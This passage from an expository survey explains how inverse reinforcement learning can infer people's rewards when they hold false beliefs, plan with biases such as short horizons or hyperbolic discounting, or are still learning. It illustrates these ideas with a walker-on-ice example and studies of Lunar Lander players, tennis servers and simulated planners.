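In the last column both beliefs shrink in proportion, so the product stays the same under both accounts. The predictions are close even in the middle column, where it would take about 250 trips, on average, for the evidence to favour the right account by 20 to 1.

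An observer can also put a prior on both unknowns and update them together, as in Dragan's slides. But watching ordinary trips never changes the odds between two pairs of values with the same product, so the observer needs some other way to find out what the walker believes.

### Learning beliefs from tasks with known rewards

One way to learn the walker's belief is to watch the walker in a task whose reward the observer knows. Suppose the walker wears a padded suit, so that a fall doesn't hurt, and pays a fine worth ten steps for each fall. A walker who believes the chance of falling is 0.2 is indifferent and takes the ice half the time. A walker who believes it is 0.4 expects to lose the equivalent of two steps by crossing, and crosses only 12 per cent of the time. The observer can infer the belief from these trips, then use it to infer θ from the ordinary trips.

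Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turned this idea into a general method:

1. Record the person doing several tasks whose rewards the observer knows.
2. Fit a single model of the internal dynamics to all these tasks, along with a separate soft Q-function for each one.
3. Give the fitted internal dynamics to an ordinary IRL method, and infer the rewards of new tasks from new demonstrations.

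The second step can't simply fit a dynamics model to the recorded next states, because those show what happened and not what the person expected. The evidence about expectations is in the actions. For task i, with known reward R_i, the soft Bellman error measures how far a Q-function is from the one that a planner would produce with the internal dynamics:

δ_i(s, a) = Q_i(s, a) − Σ_{s′} T_η(s′ | s, a) [R_i(s, a, s′) + γV_i(s′)]

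V_i is the log-sum of the Q-values, with β = 1. The method then looks for the Q-functions and the η that minimise

−Σ_i Σ_{(s, a) in D_i} log π_i(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ_i Σ_{s, a} δ_i(s, a)²

D_i is the set of demonstrations of task i, and π_i is the Boltzmann policy for Q_i. The first term is the usual likelihood. The second, with a weight set by ρ, ties the Q-functions to the known rewards and the internal dynamics. Without it, the Q-functions could simply copy the actions and η would be irrelevant. Because the program adjusts everything at once, it doesn't have to rerun the planner for every trial value of η. (Dragan's slides show the same objective with the largest Q-value in place of the log-sum.)

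If the states are continuous, the program can't check the Bellman error everywhere. Reddy and colleagues check it at states and actions sampled from random play in the real environment. They also assume that the person expects a single next state after each action, so their model could represent a walker who is sure of falling or sure of staying upright, but not one who thinks the chance of falling is 0.4. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that people seem to take uncertainty into account.

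A single training task doesn't constrain the internal dynamics enough. If someone heading for a target presses the left button, the method can infer that they expected the button to take them straight to the target. Training on many targets with the same controls rules this out, because four buttons pressed at one spot can't lead straight to 49 targets.

Reddy and colleagues also tried a restriction that they call an action-intent prior. It assumes that the person expects each action to have the real effect of some action, though perhaps not the right one:

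T_η(s′ | s, a) = Σ_c T(s′ | s, c) f_η(c | s, a)

Here T is the real dynamics, and f_η(c | s, a) is the probability that someone who takes action a intends the effect of action c. The model allows a person to think that the left button does what the down button really does, but not to expect a state that no button leads to. On a grid of 49 squares with four buttons, this restriction cuts the table of beliefs from 9,604 numbers to 784. It would be the wrong restriction for the walker. Any mixture of the two routes' real effects gives a chance of falling between 0 and 0.2, so the model can't represent a belief that the chance is 0.4.

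Others had already inferred beliefs from behaviour, but in narrower settings. Reddy and colleagues describe work by Rafferty and colleagues, who inferred students' misconceptions from how they played educational games and used the results to give personalised hints. Rafferty's method chooses from a fixed list of candidate beliefs, whereas Reddy's can fit continuous parameters.

### Tests on simulated people

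Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on a seven-by-seven grid where any square could be the target. The simulated people had mixed up what the four buttons did. Some made the same mistake everywhere, and others made different mistakes in different parts of the grid. The researchers generated 1,000 demonstrations of each training task.

With more training tasks, the learned dynamics more accurately predicted the next state the simulated people expected. Learning was much easier when the mix-up was the same everywhere. The action-intent prior helped in that case, but it helped only sometimes when the mix-up varied from place to place.

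They then inferred rewards from people who had mixed up the buttons in the same way everywhere. To judge an inferred reward, they optimised a policy for it and measured how much true reward the policy collected. A maximum causal entropy method inferred accurate rewards when it used the learned internal dynamics, but failed when it assumed that the people knew the real dynamics. Under that assumption, it treated wrong button presses as evidence of where people wanted to go.

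In another simulation, arrow keys accelerated a point towards a target. The simulated person thought that the keys set the point's velocity directly and that the point had no inertia. Reddy and colleagues based this error on an experiment in which people ignored or underestimated inertia. A person with these beliefs overshoots the target, swings back and forth around it or leaves the screen. The method recovered both false beliefs, but it used 1,000 demonstrations of each of 49 tasks, far more than most people would be willing to give.

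### Lunar Lander

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on real people using Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The flags could be in nine places, which gave nine training tasks. Twelve people had 9 to 18 practice rounds, then played 45 rounds with computer assistance and 45 without. Some had the assistance first, others second.

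Seven settings, including engine power and game speed, control the game's physics. The researchers tried 100 random combinations of settings as guesses at what players believed, and found that game speed mattered far more than the rest. The players' actions made most sense if they believed the game ran more slowly than it did.

The assistance worked without information about the player's long-term goal. At each moment, the program used the internal dynamics to infer where the player expected their action to take the craft. It then carried out the action that would have the most similar effect in the real game. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). The craft moved 30 per cent more slowly on average, and players took 84 actions a minute instead of 18. Their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose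 from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

This is good evidence that the assistance works, but weaker evidence about the players' beliefs, because nobody knows what they expected. A player with slow reactions would also act as if the game were slower than it is, and would benefit from a slower craft. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because the full one is too hard to use. The method also assumes that beliefs stay fixed, but someone playing a new game is presumably still learning.

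The assistance used a model fitted to earlier players' unassisted rounds, and fitting the model to each player's own rounds later gave the same result, so the study found an error the players shared but no differences between them. The study also didn't test reward inference, so the only evidence that learned internal dynamics improve inferred rewards comes from simulated people. For continuous tasks, Reddy and colleagues modelled beliefs with only a handful of parameters, and they say larger models would need better restrictions than the two they tried.

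### Estimating rewards and dynamics together

An observer may not have any tasks with known rewards. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, estimate everything from the same demonstrations. Their method has three sets of unknowns: the reward parameters θ, the internal dynamics η and the real dynamics, here called ψ. Apart from the starting state, the log-likelihood of a record is

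ℓ(θ, η, ψ) = Σ_t [log π_{θ,η}(a_t | s_t) + log T_ψ(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)]

The first term depends on what the person wants and believes, and the second on what really happens. The method improves all the parameters by gradient ascent. For a reward that depends on the state and action, the slope of a Q-value with respect to one belief parameter is

∂Q(s, a)/∂η_i = γ Σ_{s′} [V(s′) ∂T_η(s′ | s, a)/∂η_i + T_η(s′ | s, a) Σ_{a′} π(a′ | s′) ∂Q(s′, a′)/∂η_i]

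If a change in η_i makes good next states seem more likely, the first part raises the value of the action. The second part passes back the effects on later choices. Herman and colleagues prove that applying this equation repeatedly converges, for the same reason value iteration does.

Counting the walker's actual falls doesn't separate belief from reward, because the falls appear only in the second term of the likelihood and so affect only ψ. The count does help if the walker knows the real dynamics, because η and ψ are then the same. In that case, the count gives the believed chance of falling, and the choices give θ. Herman and colleagues assumed in their test that people know the real dynamics, because they were mainly concerned with the shortage of data on places that people avoid. Under that assumption, people's avoidance of a place is evidence about what would happen there.

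The test used a map made from a satellite image. A simulated traveller's moves succeeded with probability 0.8 on open ground and 0.3 in the forest, so the traveller had to weigh short cuts through the forest against longer but more reliable routes. Herman and colleagues compared their joint method with one that estimated the dynamics only from recorded transitions and then inferred the reward. The joint method needed far fewer demonstrations to predict behaviour well and learned more accurate dynamics. It also predicted behaviour better on a second map, using the reward and dynamics learned on the first. These results support using choices as evidence about the real dynamics, but they don't apply to people with false beliefs.

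Reddy and colleagues tested a version that did let the internal dynamics differ from the real ones. On the grid with mixed-up buttons, it inferred rewards better than chance but much worse than their own method did. Their method had the advantage of starting from tasks with known rewards, and they report that without those rewards it usually fails to learn the right internal dynamics. They relate this difficulty to Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that a person's planner can't be separated from their reward using behaviour alone.

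### What tennis servers believe

Professional sport provides tasks in which the observer has a good idea of the reward. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, assume that a server wants only to win the current service game, so that winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. On each serve, the player aims at the receiver's left, right or body. What the server needs to know is the chance that a serve in direction d lands in, p_in(d), and the chance of winning the rally if it does, p_win(d). The probability of winning the game after choosing direction d for a first serve is then

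W(d) = p_in(d) [p_win(d) W₊ + (1 − p_win(d)) W₋] + (1 − p_in(d)) W₂

W₊ is the server's probability of winning the game after winning this point, W₋ is the probability after losing it, and W₂ is the probability before a second serve. The chances may also depend on where the player served before. Servers choose a direction by the Boltzmann rule.

Anderson and colleagues estimated these chances in two ways for ten pairings of top players on hard courts, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic. They based one estimate only on the outcomes of the serves. They fitted the other to the directions the servers chose as well, and interpret it as what the server believes. When they assumed that servers plan for the whole game, these beliefs were usually too pessimistic. Andy Murray won 72 per cent of his service games against Djokovic, but the beliefs that best explained his choices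 implied that he would win 58 per cent.

The servers may not plan for the whole game. In four of the ten pairings, the best-fitting model was one in which the server thinks only about the current point. In three, it was one in which the server thinks only about the current serve, and in one it was the whole-game model. A purely descriptive model fitted best in the remaining two. Anderson and colleagues attribute the servers' shortcomings mainly to wrong beliefs, because a server with the beliefs inferred from the current-point model would gain almost nothing by planning further ahead.

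They also used the outcome-based chances to calculate the best direction for every serve. Serving in those directions raised the predicted probability of winning a service game by 6 to 20 percentage points across the ten pairings. The largest gain was Nadal's against Djokovic, from 71 to 92 per cent. Small advantages on each point add up over a game, so a player who goes from winning 50 per cent of points to 55 per cent goes from winning 50 per cent of games to 62 per cent.

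These gains are probably overestimated. A strategy that always picks the direction with the highest estimated chance will sometimes pick one whose estimate is too high by luck. Anderson and colleagues tested the strategies against 500 random variations of the estimates and still found gains. But the variations were centred on the same estimates that the strategies use, so the test can't remove this bias. Receivers would also adapt to a server who became predictable, and nobody has tried the strategies in real matches.

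Some evidence also suggests that servers don't make mistakes. In game theory, when a server and a receiver have fully adapted to each other, every direction the server uses wins equally often. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, examined nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates were very close to this prediction. Anderson and colleagues reject equal chances of winning the point in nine of their ten pairings, but in only two when they leave out the effect of earlier serves. Their tests found no significant effect of earlier serves on the outcome chances in eight of the ten pairings. The case for wrong beliefs therefore depends heavily on an effect that is hard to detect.

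Even if the servers do make mistakes, the inferred beliefs are a compromise between what they think and the true chances, because a single set of chances has to fit both the choices and the outcomes. Because the reward is fixed, other influences on a server's choices can also show up as false beliefs. For example, a server who avoids one direction because of a sore shoulder may appear to underestimate the chance of winning by serving that way.

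Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by collecting other evidence. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026) compares where college players say they aim with the best places to aim. It values each aim by averaging the values of the landing places over the scatter of the player's serves. A player could choose a poor aim by misjudging either their own accuracy or the value of a landing place.

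### When the person can't see the whole state

A person can understand the dynamics perfectly and still be wrong about the present state. In that case the record contains something the person didn't know, whereas in the intensive-care example the doctors may have known things that the record lacked.

Suppose the town grits the ice on half of all days, chosen at random, which cuts the chance of a fall from 0.2 to 0.02. The walker can't see the grit and relies on a radio report that is right 80 per cent of the time. After a report of grit, the walker estimates the chance of a fall as 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.056. After a report of bare ice, the estimate is 0.164. With θ = 15.5 and β = 1, the walker takes the short path on 68 per cent of gritted days and 45 per cent of icy ones. An observer who assumed the walker could see the grit would need θ = 63 to explain the gritted days and θ = 11 to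 explain the icy ones.

The usual model for such situations is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The person receives observations o, such as the radio report, instead of seeing the state. They plan from a belief state, which gives the probability of each state in the light of everything they have observed and done:

b_t(s) = P(s_t = s | observations and actions so far)

The Q-values then depend on b instead of s. This makes planning much harder, because even two possible states allow infinitely many belief states.

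Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, infer three things at once: the reward, the internal dynamics and how noisy the person takes their own observations to be. To avoid planning again for every trial value, they do the planning in advance:

1. Train a neural network to act well for every combination of parameters in a chosen range. The parameters are an input to the network, so it represents a whole family of possible people.
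2. For a trial combination, reconstruct the person's belief states. The observer doesn't know what the person saw, so the method fills in the most probable observation at each moment, given the real state.
3. Calculate how probable the recorded actions are for someone with those beliefs, adjust the parameters to raise that probability, and go back to step 2.

They tested the method on simulated agents in a task that neuroscientists use with animals. The agent moves through a virtual world towards a "firefly" that flashes briefly and disappears, and earns a reward for stopping close enough to it. In the simplest version, the agent moves along a line and gets no further observations. Its belief about its position relative to the firefly is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

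μ_{t+1} = μ_t + g × a_t

σ²_{t+1} = σ²_t + σ₀²

The parameter g is how far the agent thinks an action moves it, and σ₀² is how much uncertainty it thinks each step adds. An agent that overestimates g stops short of the firefly. An observer who assumed the agent knew the real g might conclude that the agent didn't much want to reach it.

The method recovered the agents' parameters about as accurately as the limited data allowed. It did the same in a two-dimensional version with continuous steering and noisy observations, where its reconstruction of the agents' changing beliefs was close to the truth. But all these agents belonged to the family of models that the method searched. Daptardar and colleagues point out that a good fit to real data wouldn't show that an animal's policy belongs to that family.

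## When the person does not plan optimally

A person can know exactly how risky the ice is and still plan badly. Suppose the walker looks only one step ahead. The long road then seems to take one step instead of three, so the routes seem to differ only in the risk of a fall, and the log-odds of the short path are −0.2θ. With β = 1, a walker who crosses the ice on a quarter of trips must have θ = 5.5. An observer who assumes full planning would infer θ = 15.5 from the same choices. At θ = 5.5 the short path is worth −2.1 and the long road −3, so this walker would cross the ice more often with full planning.

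At this junction, the short-sighted walker has the same Q-values as one who plans fully and enjoys the scenery on the long road, so observing more trips there won't distinguish them. A different junction can distinguish short sight from full planning with θ = 15.5. Where the short path saves five steps instead of two, the full planner takes it 87 per cent of the time, while the short-sighted walker ignores the extra steps and still takes it 25 per cent of the time.

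### Biases as changes to the Bellman equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe many biases in this way. They start from the ordinary Bellman update and change one part of it at a time:

V(s) ← max_a Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, a) [R_θ(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The table applies such changes to the walker, who still chooses actions from the resulting Q-values by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. The changes are from Chan and colleagues, except that the row for hyperbolic discounting uses the standard formula. Each θ is the value at which the model predicts that a quarter of trips go over the ice.

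| Bias | What changes | Setting | Inferred θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | – | 15.5 |
| Short horizon | The updates stop after h rounds | h = 2 | 10.5 |
| Short horizon | The updates stop after h rounds | h = 1 | 5.5 |
| Heavy discounting | γ is too low | γ = 0.5 | 9.2 |
| Hyperbolic discounting | A reward t steps away counts 1/(1 + kt) | k = 1 | 9.7 |
| Illusion of control | Each probability in T becomes its nth power, rescaled to add up to 1 | n = 2 | 53 |
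| Pessimism | Each probability in T gains a factor of exp(ω × the outcome's value), rescaled | ω = −0.1 | 8.4 |
| Optimism | The same, with a positive ω | ω = 0.1 | None fits |
| Loss aversion | A gain of x counts as log(1 + x), and a loss of x as −c log(1 + x) | c = 1 | About 500,000 |

The optimistic model does not fit the observed share because the more this walker minds falling, the less likely they think it is. At ω = 0.1, they would take the short path at least 76 per cent of the time whatever the value of θ. The other rows all fit the observed share perfectly.

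The very large θ for loss aversion comes from the logarithm, which makes a huge loss feel only a little worse than a large one. The parameter c has no separate effect here because the walker faces only losses, so doubling c is the same as doubling β. An observer would need to see choices that also involve gains to measure loss aversion.

Chan and colleagues also model noise and a tendency to judge an experience by its best moment. To model noise, they replace the maximum over actions with the average Q-value under the Boltzmann rule, so the person expects to make mistakes later. To model the focus on the best moment, they replace the sum of present reward R and future value V with the larger of R and (1 − α)R + αV.

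### Plans that people abandon

Hyperbolic discounting is harder to fit into one update than the table suggests, because it can make people change their minds. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but on day 30 some of them take the $100. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

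In their example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has −16, enjoying the benefits has 30, and going home has 0. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so joining looks worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

The person's behaviour depends on how they deal with this conflict. A resolute planner keeps to the original plan and exercises. A naive planner joins, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated planner foresees this and never joins. So an observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting must still decide which of the three kinds of planner to assume.

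Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, calculate naive and sophisticated plans by keeping track of the delay d between the moment of planning and each later step:

U(s, a, d) = R(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[U(s′, a′, d + 1)]

The two planners differ only in how they predict their next action, a′. The naive planner predicts it from the values at delay d + 1, which reflect what the present self wants. The sophisticated planner predicts it from the values at delay 0, because the choice will be immediate by then. Both make their real choices at d = 0.

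Chan and colleagues use a simpler update that divides R + V by 1 + kV and does not track the delay. It fails for the walker, whose values are negative. With k = 1, the update two steps from home would divide by zero. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, object that when a method makes discounting depend on the value function, time matters only through the size of the value. An observer can't use such a method to infer a person's discount function.

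Their own method estimates the discount function from decisions, and they tested it on two simulated problems. They also discuss a good reason to discount hyperbolically. Suppose a reward may disappear at a constant but unknown rate. The longer it survives, the lower the rate probably is, so a person should worry less about each further day of waiting. But this doesn't justify the naive gym member's behaviour, because someone who discounts for this reason keeps counting time from the start, as a resolute planner does, and so has no reason to abandon the plan.

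Even an observer who knows the discount function and the type of planner may not learn enough to give good advice. For example, the naive gym member behaves identically, at any β, to someone who gets a reward of 1 from buying a membership, −1 from exercising and nothing afterwards. Joining is worth 1 to both people at the start, and exercising is worth −1 to both once they have joined. But without discounting, the naive member should exercise, for a total reward of 13, and the other person should join and go home without exercising.

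Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is almost universal in tasks that end after a limited number of steps. It arises whenever people can influence which state comes next and their discounting over the first step differs from the discount factor used for the advice. Then, for every reward, another reward produces the same behaviour but a different optimal policy.

### When biased choices reveal more than optimal ones

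Chan and colleagues tested whether biases make people's wants harder to infer by simulating people whose biases the observer knew exactly. They generated 20 random MDPs, each with ten states and two actions, in which every action could lead to two next states. Three states had unknown rewards with four possible values each, which made 64 candidate reward functions. The simulated people acted for 3, 15 or 30 steps.

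With only 64 candidate rewards, the observer could calculate the exact posterior. Chan and colleagues scored this posterior by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward. Lower is better. If all 64 rewards start out equally likely, an observer who ignores the behaviour scores log 64, or 4.16.

Every type of bias except loss aversion had at least one setting that, given enough steps, led to better inference than optimal behaviour did. Optimism with ω = 3.16 did best, followed by the illusion of control with n = 0.1 and Boltzmann noise with β = 10. (An n below 1 is really the opposite of an illusion of control, since such a person treats all possible outcomes as almost equally likely.)

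The statistical comparison used the best setting of each bias, so it shows that some amounts of bias help inference. Many other settings made inference worse, especially extreme ones.

The walker's junction shows how a bias can help an observer infer the reward. Suppose θ is either 3 or 8 and the walker chooses without noise. A full planner crosses the ice whenever θ is below 10, so the observer can't tell the two values apart from the choice. A walker who looks only two steps ahead switches routes at θ = 5, and so crosses the ice at 3 and takes the long road at 8. But if the candidates were 8 and 15, only the full planner's choice would separate them. The bias moves the switching point, and whether this helps depends on which rewards the observer needs to tell apart.

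Noise helps more generally, because a noisy walker's share of short trips changes gradually with θ, whereas an optimal walker takes the long road every time at any θ above 10. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems with a single state and two actions, a Boltzmann policy identifies the reward exactly while an optimal policy reveals nothing about it, however many candidate rewards there are. The proof assumes the observer knows the whole policy, which in practice takes many observations.

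A person with a shorter planning horizon also revealed more about the rewards on a five-by-five grid of ice with a hole and two rewards. A full planner always took a detour to the reward worth 4, whether the nearer one was worth 0 or 1. A person who looked five steps ahead went for the nearer reward only when it was worth 1, so their choice showed its value.

Chan and colleagues also simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible rewards. They estimated the reward by an approximate Bayesian method and by a second method that returns a single best estimate:

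| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Similarity of estimated and true weights | Reward from planning with the estimate, as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.940 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 1.38 | 0.350 | 0.86 |

When the driver planned seven steps ahead, it merged similarly under all four rewards, so the log loss was almost exactly the prior's, log 4 = 1.39. When drivers planned fewer steps ahead, those who cared a lot about speed left the road to overtake, and the others merged. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, though they haven't tried this with real people.

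### Why mistaking bias for noise can be worse than ignoring the data

The observer gets these benefits only if its model of the bias is roughly right. When Chan and colleagues' observer treated every biased person as a Boltzmann chooser with β = 10, the loss from the wrong model was far larger than any difference between biases, and in some cases the posterior was worse than the prior.

Suppose a walker with θ = 5 looks one step ahead. The log-odds of the short path are −1, the same as for a full planner with θ = 15. An observer considers θ = 5 and θ = 15 equally likely, then sees one short trip and three long ones. If the observer assumes full planning, they give the true value a probability of 0.12. After 40 trips in the same proportions, the odds against it are about 500 million to 1. If the observer assumes one-step planning, they give the true value a probability of 0.72 after four trips,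 and odds of about 12,000 to 1 in its favour after 40.

Biased behaviour can be both more informative and more misleading than optimal behaviour. It is more informative if it changes more when the reward changes. But to infer the reward, the observer needs the right model of how the person plans. With the wrong model, the observer can take behaviour that is strong evidence for one reward as strong evidence for another.

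An imperfect model of the bias can still help. In many of the simulations, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. Treating a person with a short horizon as a heavy discounter, or the reverse, also worked better than assuming noise.

### Assuming a bias and inferring its strength

An observer who suspects a particular bias can treat its strength as another unknown. Evans and colleagues infer a person's rewards, beliefs, discount rate k and noise level together, along with whether the person is naive, sophisticated or doesn't discount. They start from uniform priors over a limited range of each quantity and calculate the posterior on a grid of possible values.

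The test case is a small town with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. Each place gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a donut can be tempting when it is nearby without being the best choice overall. Alice starts along the shortest route to the cafe but goes into a donut shop on the way, although the chain's other branch was closer to where she started. Beth takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids this shop.

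If Alice knows the town, her route suggests either a lot of noise or naive planning. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donut, because otherwise she would have gone to the closer branch. But she can't value it so much more that she could have resisted the donut. Beth could be a sophisticated planner who took a detour to avoid temptation, or she may have wanted noodles and not known that the noodle shop was closed.

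In another case, a person goes to the donut chain twice and takes Beth's detour to the cafe once. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the cafe. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the detour as noise.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with those of human judges. The 120 people who had seen evidence that the walker knew the town and liked the cafe rated temptation as the best explanation of both Alice's and Beth's routes. Participants without that background more often suggested false beliefs or a preference for one donut shop over the other, and the model also ranked these explanations higher. In the case with two donut trips, 54 per cent of 50 people thought that the person preferred the cafe, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is consistent with an even split.

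The human judges were also guessing, so their agreement with the model shows that it reasons somewhat as people do, not that it finds true preferences. The method also depends on having the right bias on the list. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. An observer whose list contained only hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

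### Learning the planner from many tasks

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the whole planner from data, so that they would not have to specify a bias in advance. Their neural network takes a map and a reward and returns a policy, using layers that imitate ten rounds of value iteration. The program first adjusts the network on tasks with known rewards until its policies match the person's. It can then hold the network fixed and adjust an unknown reward until the policies match again.

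Armstrong and Mindermann's argument means that this can't work without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that people plan in the same way across similar tasks, and added one of two others:

- **The observer knows the rewards of some tasks.** The program learns the planner from those tasks and uses it to infer the remaining rewards.
- **People are close to optimal.** The program first trains the network to copy a simulated optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

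They tested both versions on simulated people in 14-by-14 mazes with seven rewarded or penalised squares. Each test used 8,000 complete policies, each for a different maze. The first version was given the rewards for 7,000 of those mazes. The second was given no rewards, but also used 7,000 simulated optimal policies.

The six kinds of planner were optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident about the most likely outcome, and underconfident. Each came with and without Boltzmann noise. The table shows what share of the maximum true reward an optimal planner collected when it used the inferred reward, averaged over the six kinds.

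| Observer's planner | People without noise | People with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% |
| Network learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network learned without known rewards | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimal choices | 96% | 48% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning people's biases. That holds for people who act without noise. For them, learning the planner was no better than assuming optimality, and an exact planner beat both. For people who act with noise, the exact planner did badly, and learning from known rewards gave the best results. The study didn't include an exact planner that allowed for substantial noise, so we can't tell from it whether such a planner would also have beaten the learned one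 there.

Starting from an optimal planner was essential. When the researchers instead trained the network and rewards together from scratch, acting on the inferred rewards earned only 3 per cent of the maximum. Yet for optimal demonstrators, this version predicted actions in new mazes with 72 per cent accuracy, against 64 per cent for the version that started from an optimal planner. Choosing between the two by predictive accuracy alone would therefore have favoured the one with worse rewards.

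### Inferring how far ahead people look

A narrower approach is to assume that people differ mainly in their planning horizon, and to infer each person's horizon. The task has to be long enough for the horizon to affect what people do. On the walker's map, nobody could tell a walker who looks three steps ahead from one who looks thirty, because no route has more than three steps.

Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*. Their simulated planners faced a tree of hidden rewards, took a penalty to reveal some of them, and then chose a path. The planners looked one, two or three steps ahead, and an observer had to infer this planning horizon. In a tree two levels deep, the observer did no better than chance (33 per cent). In one test with a five-level tree, the observer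 identified every horizon correctly. But in a separate simulation, accuracy was 69 per cent for that tree and 72 per cent for a six-level tree, so the horizon remained uncertain even in the best trees.

The horizon may also change from moment to moment. To allow for this, Kim and colleagues' model of pedestrians and drivers trains several policies on one shared reward. Each policy adds up the rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for everything later. The sums cover 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps for pedestrians and between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds for drivers. Another network learns how much weight to give each policy in each state.

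Part of the model's gain in accuracy over standard adversarial IRL comes from letting the weights change within each episode. When the researchers held them constant, accuracy fell from 64.7 to 61.7 per cent for the 52 pedestrians and from 71.8 to 67.5 per cent for the 47 drivers.

The inferred rewards changed less than the predictions. Rewards from the new model and from standard adversarial IRL had an average correlation of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Rewards from two training runs of the new model were only slightly more correlated, at about 0.80 and 0.87.

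Kim and colleagues also compared the inferred depths with questionnaires. Pedestrians whose depth varied more between states reported less anxiety (r = −0.30, p = 0.033). After the researchers controlled for how well people did the task, the correlation shrank to −0.23 and was no longer significant (p = 0.108).

Kim and colleagues tested whether impulsivity correlated with how much a person's depth changed near a vehicle. After they controlled for task score, the correlation was 0.42 for drivers (p = 0.003) and −0.25 for pedestrians (p = 0.080). They explain the opposite signs by noting that depth tends to rise near other cars on the highway and fall near cars at the crossing. On this reading, impulsive people shift further in the usual direction. But the strong result for drivers needs replication, because it relies on a measure that agreed poorly between training runs, with a reliability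 of 0.17 to 0.28.

These numbers also may not measure foresight. Every policy includes an estimate of later rewards, so even a "shallow" policy takes the future into account, unlike the one-step walker. Kim and colleagues call the depth a proxy and suggest testing it by putting people under time pressure, which should make them plan less far ahead.

### People who are still learning

All these methods assume that the person plans the same way throughout the record. But someone new to a task may still be learning how it works, and someone trying films from different genres may not yet know which they like.

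Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, show that a person's learning can reveal their preferences. Suppose there are two buttons, and each gives an apple half the time and a banana half the time. A person who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so their choices reveal nothing. A beginner who presses a button and gets an apple will tend to press it again if they like apples, and switch if they don't. The observer has to know which fruit came out to learn from the beginner's next choice, but doesn't need to know whether a walker who already knows the risk fell.

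Watching a person learn a task can reveal differences between rewards that shaping hides once the person is experienced. Giles and Chan took one reward and three shaped versions of it, which all lead to the same Boltzmann policy once a person knows the task. The simulated learner started with every Q-value at zero and adjusted the values after each attempt, so the four rewards produced different behaviour during learning. Over 500 attempts with β = 5, the observer became almost certain which reward the learner had. This requires the observer to know the learning rule and the starting Q-values.

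On a small grid with 25 candidate rewards, learners were more informative than experienced people at β = 2 and less informative at β = 10. When the observer treated a learner as experienced, the posterior probability of the true reward was barely above its prior of 4 per cent, even after 181 attempts. The earliest attempts were the most misleading, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them. Errors in the details of the learning rule mattered less. For one learner, the true reward still had a probability of at least 20 per cent across most of the settings the observer might have assumed.

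Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can infer without knowing the person's learning rule. If the observer knows only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, the observer can find the best action by guessing that it is whatever the person did last. But the observer isn't guaranteed to learn more than that, because someone who picks the same action every time could like it far more than the others or like them all equally.

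The observer can learn more if the person follows the Boltzmann rule throughout, using estimates of the rewards that become accurate over time. For a single repeated choice, Abdel Sadek and colleagues take p_t(a), the share of earlier choices that went to action a, and estimate

R_t(a) = (1/β) [log p_t(a) − average of log p_t over all actions] + constant

They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no action's reward is wrong by more than

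(2/βκ) √(2 log(2|A|(T − 1)/δ) / (t − 1)) + f(t − 1) / (κ(t − 1))

Here T is the length of the record, and f(t − 1) bounds the total error in the person's estimates over the first t − 1 choices. The number κ is the smallest probability of any action, either in the record so far or for a fully trained person. The first term is sampling error, and the second comes from the person's early mistakes. Both shrink with time if κ stays well above zero and the person learns fast enough. The observer must also know β and the sum of the rewards; the sum fixes the constant.

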